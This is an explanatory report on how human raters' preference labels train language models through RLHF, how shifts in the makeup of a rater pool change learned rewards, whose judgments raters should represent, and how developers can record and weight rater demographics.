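# Rater pools in AI training: who labels the data, how the pool changes, and how to monitor and correct for it

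## How raters' judgments become training data

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of human writing. After pretraining it writes fluently, but it also reproduces the insults, errors and bad advice in the collection. Developers then train it further toward the behavior they want, and much of that work relies on human judgment. They pay people, called raters, to read the model's outputs and label which of two is better, or whether one is harmful. Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. A dataset's rater pool is everyone whose labels went into it, with each person weighted by the number of labels they supplied. The pool's composition is the share of its labels that comes from each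 group of raters.

Raters disagree, and training turns their disagreements into a single set of tendencies: what the model treats as harmful, the tone it takes, and how it handles politics and other contested questions. This report calls those tendencies the model's "values", without implying that the model holds convictions. Raters are not their only source. Anthropic also trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a written statement of the values and behavior the company intends. Anthropic still uses human labels. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical report that accompanies the model), as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to workers on data platforms.

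### From a choice to a label

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a rater judged better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected such labels at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. A rater comparing two such summaries reads the post and, following the researchers' standard, picks the summary they think would more faithfully convey the post to someone who could not see it. The training example consists of the post, the two summaries and the choice, but not the rater's reasons.

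Developers collect raters' judgments in different formats. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters write a prompt, choose between two outputs and grade the choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. For the successor models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained only on pairs in the two strongest grades and discarded pairs of similar outputs. This filter limits what a model can learn from raters, because it removes their slight preferences from the training data.

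A label reliably records one person's choice between particular outputs, on one occasion, under particular instructions, but that choice may not reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of behavioral research in which people made up preferences on the spot from cues in the context, or understood the same question differently.

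### From labels to a reward

The standard method for using these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Ouyang and colleagues' version, raters first write example answers, which the language model learns to imitate. The researchers then train a second model, the reward model, on the preference labels to give any output a numerical score. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Raters see neither these prompts nor the answers, so the reward model's scores are used in place of raters' judgments.

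The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It suits contests between players of fixed ability whose individual games are partly luck. Write r(X) for the reward, or score, of output X. The model sets the probability that X beats Y to the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

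Equal rewards give a 50% chance that X is chosen. A gap of 1 in favor of X raises this to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds −log P(chosen output beats rejected output) to the loss. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

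*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula as reward-model training, but replaces the reward model's score for each output with a measure of how far training has raised or lowered that output's probability. Developers also replace some human labels with those of an AI judge, a model that compares the outputs, often against written principles, and chooses between them.

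Both shortcuts leave open whose judgment counts. Direct preference optimization still merges the labels of people who disagree, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and people still have to agree on the principles that an AI judge applies.

### Two groups and one score

Suppose that raters come from two groups. Over many comparisons, group A prefers X to Y 70% of the time and group B prefers X 40% of the time. The pool's overall preference for X is then an average of the two rates, with each group's share of the labels as its weight:

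pooled preference = (A's share × 70%) + (B's share × 40%)

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same construction in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, with every annotator weighted equally. They show that a reward matches the pooled preference only if the gap r(X) − r(Y) equals the log odds of that preference, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the pooled share that prefers X. This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the gap.

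| Share of labels from A | Share from B | Pooled preference for X | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 80% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | −0.41 |

If the pool moves from an even split to 80/20, the pooled preference rises from 55% to 64% and the fitted gap from 0.20 to 0.58, even though no rater's preferences have changed. The 9-point rise is the 30-point increase in group A's share multiplied by the 30-point difference between the groups on this pair (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). On a pair where the groups agree, the same change in composition would leave the pooled preference unchanged. If A's share falls below one third, the reward model scores Y above X.

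A developer cannot learn any of this from the labels alone. A pool in which every rater prefers X 55% of the time produces the same tally as one split evenly between A and B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that annotator types cannot be identified from pairwise choices. To learn which groups are in the pool, a developer needs some record of the raters.

Votes can also be combined by majority rule instead of a weighted average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers reduce several labels on a pair to the majority verdict before training. With three raters drawn at random for each pair, X would win the vote about 57% of the time in the even pool and 70% in the 80/20 pool. The fitted gaps become 0.30 and 0.87, so this seemingly neutral cleaning step enlarges the effect of the change in the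 pool's composition. With a very large panel, X would win nearly every vote in both pools, and the labels would no longer reflect changes in the pool's composition until the majority flipped.

With more than two outputs, a single score for each may not match the pool's preferences exactly. Dong and colleagues give a case where the pool prefers the first output to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by two to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. With unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their average chance of beating the other candidates. Halpern and colleagues observe that this favors broadly acceptable answers over answers that some raters love and others reject. The makeup of the pool therefore affects which answers count as broadly acceptable.

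Real training is messier than the example. To limit costs, only one contractor labeled most of the comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues' dataset, so the averaging happens across many similar comparisons rather than within a single pair. Reward models can also fail to learn how much annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which annotators split and pairs on which they largely agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. The figures in the table are what a perfectly fitted model would learn, not a forecast for any particular model, and later training can magnify even a small gap.

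### What can change the labels

Suppose a developer sees only that the preference for X has risen from 55% to 64% between two batches of labels. Any of four changes could have produced this rise. The pool may have shifted to 80% A and 20% B. It may still be evenly split, with both groups now liking X more, A at 79% and B at 49%. Raters may have new instructions to reward something that X does well. Or a newer model may have written the outputs that stand in for X.

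Drift is a change over time in a pool's labels that comes from the raters, either because the pool's composition changes or because raters within a group start to judge differently. Changes caused by new instructions or new outputs are not drift. The distinction matters because drift, unlike a developer's rewrite of the instructions, can happen without anyone choosing it.

The best evidence that judges themselves change comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Returning voters became harsher, with the share rising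 by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared them with their own earlier votes, although they could identify a voter only by network address. Newcomers also became harsher. Among first recorded votes on the same pair, the share rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival.

Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024. That is reassuring for preference labels, but less so for labels of whether an output is acceptable, since only the latter depend on a standard that the rater carries from one occasion to the next. It is uncertain how far the finding transfers, because Arena voters are volunteers who write their own prompts. A flat overall share could also hide opposite movements on individual pairs of answers, including politically or morally contested ones.

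Raters' judgments might also shift with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, treat the preference in a dataset as an average over the states raters were in when they judged, much as the pooled preference is an average over groups. Collecting more labels averages out the effect if raters' good and bad days are independent and balance out, but doesn't help if months of distressing material push many raters in the same direction. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet shown the effect in preference data used for training.

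The same rater can give opposite labels under different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater comparing a detailed answer to a dangerous request with a refusal could favor the answer under the first rule and the refusal under the second. Subtler differences in wording can change whose standards raters apply. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts asking which output best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find an output offensive. Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that their trained model hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about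 what one can know.

The outputs change because developers keep improving the model that writes them. Meta collected the *Llama 2* labels in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings climbed steeply. Meta attributes this to its newer models more often producing two good answers, which raters found hard to choose between. That is plausible, but over the same weeks Meta also brought in more raters, the existing ones gained practice, and the prompts became harder by design. We cannot tell from the trend how much each of these changes contributed.

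The same doubt applies when a reward model predicts new labels poorly. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in commercial use, reward models picked the preferred output in later batches about 55–60% of the time for fixed conversations and 50–55% for interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%. *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that the data may have shifted or the task may have become harder. A changed rater pool could produce the same figures, and only a comparison that keeps the prompts, outputs and instructions fixed could distinguish these explanations.

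## Deciding whose judgments the raters should stand for

Before calling a rater pool skewed, a developer needs to define a target population, meaning the people or written policy whose judgments the labels should reproduce. In the earlier two-group example, moving from an even pool to one that is 80% group A raised the preference for X from 55% to 64%. Whether that change improved the labels depends on the target population.

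| Target | Preference for X that would match it | Even pool (55%) | 80/20 pool (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public that is half A and half B | 55% | matches | 9 points too high |
| A user base that is 80% A | 64% | 9 points too low | matches |
| A written policy under which Y is the better answer | 0% | 55 points too high | 64 points too high |

No mix of the two groups would match the written policy, because even a pool drawn entirely from B would choose X 40% of the time. A developer who wants the ratings to match the policy needs to change the raters' instructions, not only who it recruits.

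The field's open questions include who should give feedback and for what purpose, according to Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, who published the PRISM dataset of preferences in 2024. Coyne approaches both questions through the role that raters play. Raters can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence about something, or hold authority to decide. Each role has its own target, and therefore its own test for whether drift is a problem.

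### Raters as an extension of the designers

In this role, raters answer as the designers would if the designers had time to read every output. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI. "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," they wrote. They drafted the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room and screened applicants partly for agreement with their own labels.

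They met that target only in part. Ouyang and colleagues list the labelers' preferences first among the influences on the model and their own second. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers also list the customers whose prompts filled the dataset, who came mostly from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. They said they were not claiming that they, the labelers or the customers were the right source of preferences.

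The main argument for extension is accountability. A company that sets the standard itself cannot blame its raters when the model does harm. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks to people, which matters most for style. A written standard also gives outsiders something to criticize. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

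Under this role, drift matters when raters agree with the designers less often than before on comparable items. If new raters from another country apply the policy as well as the old ones did, the change in composition does no harm. Coyne goes further, arguing that concerns about representation are misplaced under this role and that one would expect the pool to resemble the designers. The developer should train raters on worked examples, compare their labels with the designers' own and overrule mistakes. But when careful raters keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the cause is more likely a gap in the policy than rater error, and the designers should fill it.

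### Raters as evidence

Designers cannot have raters apply their judgment to questions they are not equipped to judge themselves. Few designers know whether a medication dose is correct, or how an insult sounds to the people it targets. Raters who do know can give the designers a reason to change their minds, which is not part of the job if raters are only meant to apply the designers' views.

When a question is factual, the labels should match the facts, so raters need relevant knowledge. A majority vote can be a sensible way to combine their answers. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so adding unqualified raters lowers accuracy. Drift in the pool matters when it makes the labels less accurate. Agreement among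 raters is a poor substitute for checking accuracy, since raters can come to share the same error.

Other questions concern what a community thinks, such as whether most people in a country would find a joke offensive. For these, the target is the spread of opinion in that community. The developer should sample raters in proportion to the community's makeup, or weight the labels to match it, and keep the percentages, because reducing a 60/40 split to a single verdict discards the spread. In the running example, a move to 80% A is harmful drift if the community is still evenly divided. But if both groups in the community have come to like X more, and the raters have changed with them, the labels still reflect the community's opinion correctly.

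Coyne distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one. A representative pool, sampled proportionally, is the default for measuring a community's views. Finding harms that outsiders would miss requires a diverse pool, with people in many different situations, including groups too small to have much influence in a proportional sample.

Developers often blur the roles. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant, published in 2022, as mostly an evidence design, because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret both words for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. But the researchers also ran a channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne argues diluted the workers' independent judgment with the researchers' own. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because raters told only to judge whether an output is "harmless" will each pick their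 own standard.

### Raters with authority to decide

Reasonable people disagree about some questions that no standard or additional expertise could settle, such as how a chatbot should handle abortion or immigration. The argument for giving raters authority in these cases is that a fair procedure can still produce a decision that the losing side has reason to accept, whereas a few employees imposing their own view cannot. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature".

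Being paid to label does not give raters this standing. Coyne suggests that, to have it, the group must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer must agree to treat its decisions as binding, at least within limits. The target is whatever a properly chosen group decides. Drift is therefore a problem when the selection stops being fair, for instance because one side drops out or the developer removes people for disagreeing with it, but not when the group changes its mind after hearing arguments. The developer's job is to draw the sample, tell participants what their decisions will control, fix the voting rule in advance and then not interfere with the result.

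Two public-input exercises come close to this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. After trouble with the data in a pilot, they also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

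The researchers divided participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.28. The cutoff for selection was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% agreement in each group. Unlike a simple vote share, the score does not depend on the groups' sizes. In the running example, it stays at 0.28 when the pool moves to 80% A, provided the method still finds the same two groups.

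The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with the constitution Anthropic was then using, and placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each set, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Training on the public's principles did not measurably tilt the model toward either side of US politics. It did make the model's answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group's opinions, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. Because there was only one model per constitution,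 some of these differences could be due to chance. The public also chose only the principles, and both models learned helpfulness from the same existing human labels.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches the participants' judgments, because earlier training on human preferences had probably shaped how the model interpreted it. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

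One result was a clearer rule on political persuasion. The old wording allowed "general" persuasive content. The new wording, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), allows such content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign. It still bans manipulation that exploits the traits of a person or group. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two other changes with substantial support among participants. OpenAI rejected political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of mass targeting, and postponed allowing erotica for adults until it had done more research and product work.

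OpenAI's participants did not hold authority by Coyne's test. The company chose the prompts, its internal reviewers could reject the results, and nobody took the final wording back to the participants. They supplied useful evidence about public preferences, but a company that describes such an exercise as the public's decision shifts responsibility onto people who did not make the final decision. Anthropic's participants had more influence because their votes determined which principles were included. The researchers still wrote the opening examples, moderated the statements and set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

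### Objections to each target

A representative sample can still be wrong, because most people may believe a medical myth or see no harm in a slur that never targets them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar worry about Anthropic's exercise, which it describes as a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula answers part of the objection, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that clearly disagrees. But it protects only groups that show up as voting blocs. If 5% of a bloc rejects a principle and the rest agree with it, the bloc still registers 95% agreement, even if the principle would hurt that 5%.

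A better reply is to limit what the sample decides. People who can check the facts still decide factual questions, and some protections are not put to a vote. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving a minority group's labels extra weight when an output affects that group disproportionately. The difficulty is that, in practice, the developer sets these limits. OpenAI, for example, overruled its participants when it refused to allow tailored political content. It had a good reason, because the participants had judged single answers without considering what the same permission would allow at scale, but OpenAI itself decided that the reason was good enough.

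The complaint against extension is that nobody elected the designers. OpenAI partly concedes this in its October 2025 Model Spec, which includes the principle that humanity should control how AI behavior is shaped (OpenAI, 2025). Defenders can reply that nobody elected the raters either, that published rules are open to challenge, and that users can override many defaults. This reply is convincing for tone and formatting, which a dissatisfied user can change, but much weaker for political persuasion, which affects people who never chose the product.

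The third difficulty is that a global service has no agreed reference population. Counting every person equally gives India and China great weight, counting every country equally favors small states, and counting users favors the places that adopted the product first. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people using representative samples from five countries. Larger samples like these give a firm basis for describing each country, but they don't settle how to combine the countries.

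A developer can nevertheless name a bounded population, as Huang and colleagues did with US adults, and limit its claims to that population. It can also test whether the choice of population changes the winner. In the running example, X stays ahead as long as group A makes up more than a third of the population. If every plausible definition of the population puts A above a third, the developer can choose X without choosing a definition, although the strength of the preference will still vary. If the definitions give different winners, statistical methods can't determine which definition to use, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

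### Choosing a target for three tasks

Coyne recommends a separate labeling process for each quality, because a single question such as "Which answer is better?" mixes several qualities. Here is how that might work for three common tasks.

When raters check factual accuracy, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, the target is the correct answer and the raters' judgments are evidence of it. The developer should hire pharmacists or others who can check clinical references, and resolve disagreements by going back to those references. Using a sample that mirrors the public would add error, as would deferring to the first impressions of the designers, who have no special knowledge of dosing.

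**Harm ratings.** Rating harm involves at least two questions that need different raters. Specialists should judge whether instructions for making a poison would work, because that is a factual question. Whether a joke demeans people depends on a community's standards, so those ratings should reflect the distribution of opinion among adults in the country where the product operates. The group the joke targets should be sampled heavily enough to report its ratings separately. Suppose 70% of a group making up 5% of the population finds the joke demeaning, against 10% of everyone else. The overall figure would be 13%, which hides the much higher rate within the group. The developer should decide how much offense justifies a refusal and put that decision in a written policy, because the developer is accountable for the consequences.

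**Political tone.** In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants in OpenAI's exercise rated criteria for a chatbot's answer about universal basic income. Taking a clear side and presenting both sides each received positive average ratings. No expert can say which is right, and the choice affects a public debate that involves more people than the company's customers. The best target is therefore the decision of a randomly drawn panel of adults from the country concerned, under a rule that requires support from opposing camps. The panel would decide when the model should take a position and how it should present disagreement, but not what the facts are.

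The panel can write the rule and decide a set of test cases rather than label thousands of outputs itself. Ordinary raters, whatever their own politics, can then apply the rule on the panel's behalf. If the developer isn't willing to be bound by the panel, it should name its own policy as the target and call the panel a consultation.

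## Recording who the raters are

After choosing a target population, a developer needs to find out how far its raters differ from that population. The labels don't contain this information, so someone has to ask the raters. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each published some results from such surveys between 2020 and 2022. The models involved are now several generations old, and the raters for current models may be different kinds of people. The surveys are still useful as examples of what can go wrong when a developer counts its raters.

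### What developers published from 2020 to 2022

Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT at OpenAI, sent their roughly 40 contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The reported nationalities were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These percentages fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

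The survey's categories made the labelers' backgrounds even less clear, because the published list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians. Ten of the 19 chose "Southeast Asian", although only the four Filipinos had a Southeast Asian nationality, so some of the Bangladeshis probably picked the nearest option. Ouyang and colleagues then described their labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but by nationality that is true of only 7 of the 18.

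Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had surveyed the labelers on OpenAI's summarization project and received 21 replies. Of those who replied, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and 43% were White, compared with 32% White in the InstructGPT survey. The two surveys are only weak evidence of a move away from American raters, because the American shares come from about 9 of 20 people in the earlier survey and 3 of 18 in the later one. If both sets of replies were random draws from one population, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time.

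*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's pool of 324 US-based crowdworkers, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker did red teaming, which meant trying to provoke a model into harmful output and, at every turn, picking the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic used many of those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. Of the 115 workers who filled in a demographic survey, 82% were White, 64% had a college degree, one was Hispanic, and none was under 25.

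When DeepMind recruited raters for its chatbot Sparrow, it accepted only UK-based native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the resulting raters were 81% White and 54% female.

| Raters described by | Nationality or residence | White | Younger raters | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
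| Stiennon and colleagues | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% | 43% under 30 | 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32% | 74% under 35 | 89% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | all US-based | 82% | 25% under 35 | 64% |
| *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | all UK residents | 81% | 48% under 35 | 100%, by rule |

These four pools have little in common apart from a high level of education, even though the developers collected the data within a few years of one another and for similar purposes. Treating any one pool as typical of raters in general would have been wrong about the other three. None of the four sets of results includes raters' political leaning, and this gap matters because much of the debate about these models' values concerns politics.

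### Disclosures since 2024

*STAR* (2024), another red-teaming project, also used only US residents, and reported their ethnicity, gender, disability, age and religion. About 24% were Black and 13% Hispanic, compared with 9% and 1% of the Anthropic workers who answered. Two pools from the same country doing similar work can differ a good deal, so describing raters only as "US-based" leaves out a lot about who they are.

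In *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), people in several Asian countries judged whether models' answers about images were safe and culturally appropriate. The project involved Google DeepMind, the industry consortium MLCommons and many other institutions. The vendor's roster covered all 12 Indian raters. For the raters in Singapore and some of those in Korea, the team relied on a voluntary, anonymous survey after the work was over, and 34 of 107 contributors replied.

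The recorded traits also varied by country. The vendor in Singapore did not record the raters' religion, even though they had to say whether an answer broke a religious taboo. The roster in India included religion, and all eight raters working in Hindi and Tamil were Hindu. Disclosing this lets readers ask whether a Muslim or Christian rater would have judged a particular answer the same way, which they cannot do for Singapore.

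In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 raters which of two courses of action was better in everyday dilemmas. The team, largely from Google Research, reported demographics by the number of ratings each group supplied. Its figures add up to about 55% of ratings from Americans, 39% from people in England and 7% from everyone else.

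Both teams collected their ratings to evaluate models, so their figures are not evidence of who labels the training data for Google's Gemini or for any other company's models.

### Counting labels instead of heads

The makeup of a rater pool should be measured by each group's share of the labels, because a reward model learns from labels and some raters supply far more of them than others. Suppose a pool has 100 raters, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Twenty prolific raters supply 80% of the labels, or 4% each, and the other 80 raters supply the remaining 20%, or 0.25% each. If 18 of the prolific raters belong to group A, that group supplies 80% of the labels even though it is half of the pool.

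| | Raters from A | Raters from B | Labels from A | Labels from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prolific raters | 18 | 2 | 72% | 8% |
| 80 other raters | 32 | 48 | 8% | 12% |
| Whole pool | 50 | 50 | 80% | 20% |

A survey that counted raters would report an even pool, but the labels are split 80/20, as in the earlier example. The pool's preference for X is therefore 64%, whereas an even split of labels would give 55%. The labels could shift from an even split to 80/20 without anyone joining or leaving the pool, if the A raters started working longer hours.

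Concentration also makes a pool less stable than its headcount suggests. The effective number of raters measures this. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for each rater's share of the labels:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If all 100 raters had a 1% share, the sum would be 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 and the effective number would be 100. In the pool above, the prolific raters add 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum, and the others add 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0005. The effective number is 1 / 0.0325, or about 31.

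The squares come from the formula for the variance of a weighted average. The pool's preference for X is the average of each rater's rate of choosing X, weighted by label share. If raters are drawn independently from a population in which those rates have a standard deviation of σ, the pool's preference has a standard deviation of σ divided by the square root of the effective number. With σ at 20 percentage points, that is 2 points for 100 equally active raters and 3.6 points for the concentrated pool, the same as for about 31 equally active raters. If one prolific rater who chooses X 90% of the time leaves, and a newcomer who chooses it 20% of the time takes over the work, the pool's preference falls by 2.8 points. The same swap among the occasional raters would lower it by less than 0.2 points.

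The effective number of raters is also worth computing within each group. Group B has 50 members, but two of them each supply 20% of its labels, so its effective number is only about 11, compared with about 22 for group A. Any claim about what group B prefers would depend heavily on those two people.

These proportions are close to real ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's data when the company first reviewed them. The effective number of raters was therefore at most about 31, however many others shared the remaining 20%. Anthropic read these workers' conversations, looking for sophisticated and varied ones, and kept the workers it liked for the rest of the project. Its judgment of about 20 people's writing style therefore helped decide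 whose preferences the assistant learned. Anthropic later hired more people through the freelancing site Upwork and did not keep the mix of workers fixed.

In the red-teaming data, about 50 of some 300 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. If labels followed the same pattern, the effective number of raters was at most about 77. Pay is probably part of the reason, since Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues noticed some of these workers reusing a template that asked for an insulting word for one group after another. They checked whether the most prolific workers had distorted the main results about which models were harder to attack, and found no distortion. That supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't show whose idea of harm the harmlessness scores reflect, because a worker can shift every model's scores in the same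 direction without changing the ranking.

The effective number measures only concentration. Thirty-one equally active raters, all from group A, would have the same effective number as the pool in the table, so a developer needs to report it alongside the pool's composition.

### How to take a census of raters

The developer should choose which traits to record based on the target population. If the target is adults in one country, the survey should use that country's census categories, as Ganguli and colleagues did, so that the developer can compare the raters directly with the population. The InstructGPT survey shows the danger of giving an international pool a list of categories designed for a different population. A short pilot with an "other, please specify" box would have exposed the missing category. Country, first language, age, gender and education suit most tasks. The survey should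 also ask about religion and political leaning when raters judge religious or political content. Every sensitive question needs a "prefer not to say" option, and the developer should report how many people chose it.

For some tasks, raters' knowledge matters more than their background. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers could tell if instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine would work, and suggested letting workers flag attacks that needed an expert. A census should therefore record relevant training and jobs. It is less clear how useful raters' own assessments are. Ouyang and colleagues, who for legal reasons could not hire by demographic group, asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The answers helped with selection, but a candidate can feel comfortable with a subject without knowing it well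 or belonging to the group concerned.

The best time to ask raters about themselves is before their first label. A survey at the end of a project misses people who have left, and they may differ from those who stayed. For example, OpenAI's summarization team dismissed its lowest-performing workers during the project. Questions about traits that can change, such as country of residence or political leaning, need to be repeated, perhaps once a year. The developer should then work out the mix of raters for each batch of labels separately, because a single figure for a year-long project can hide a complete turnover of raters.

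When a lab records who its raters are, it should count only the labels it keeps. On some tasks, DeepMind used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. If a filter like this removes more people from one group than another, a count of everyone who took part will misdescribe who labeled the training data.

The hardest choice is whether to keep raters' survey answers anonymous or link them to their labels. Raters depend on the developer for work, and some will not disclose a disability or their sexual orientation if a manager could see it. Stiennon and colleagues kept their survey anonymous and told labelers that it would not affect hiring or firing. But nobody can weight anonymous answers by how many labels each rater produced. The same team had a profile for each labeler and weighted its average agreement rate by how much work each had done, but it could not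 weight the nationality and age figures this way. Anonymity also prevents developers from testing whether raters' demographics affect their labels. Ganguli and colleagues say that they could not examine whether workers' demographics influenced their attacks, because they had collected the data anonymously.

For training data, linked answers are worth the extra trouble. The vendor or a separate team can store them under random codes, match the codes to labels, and give the people who manage raters only the totals for each group. Raters should know about this before they accept the work. Where linking is impossible, raters can still estimate in an anonymous survey how many labels they have supplied, choosing from broad ranges. These estimates allow a crude weighting of the responses, although people may misremember.

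### When raters don't answer

A survey that only some raters answer misrepresents the pool when response rates differ between groups. Suppose half the raters belong to group A and half to group B, and 60% of A but only 30% of B reply. Two thirds of the replies will come from A, but the replies alone won't show that A is overrepresented. The overall response rate would be 45%, close to that of the InstructGPT survey, which 19 of about 40 raters answered.

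One safeguard is to calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. Four known Filipinos in a pool of about 40 is 10%, and if all 22 or so contractors of unknown nationality were also Filipino, the share would be 65%. The published 22% is within that range, and the survey alone isn't enough to narrow it. With linked data, the developer should do the same calculation counting labels instead of raters. In the pool of 100 described earlier, one missing reply from a prolific rater would leave as much of the data unexplained as 16 missing replies from occasional raters.

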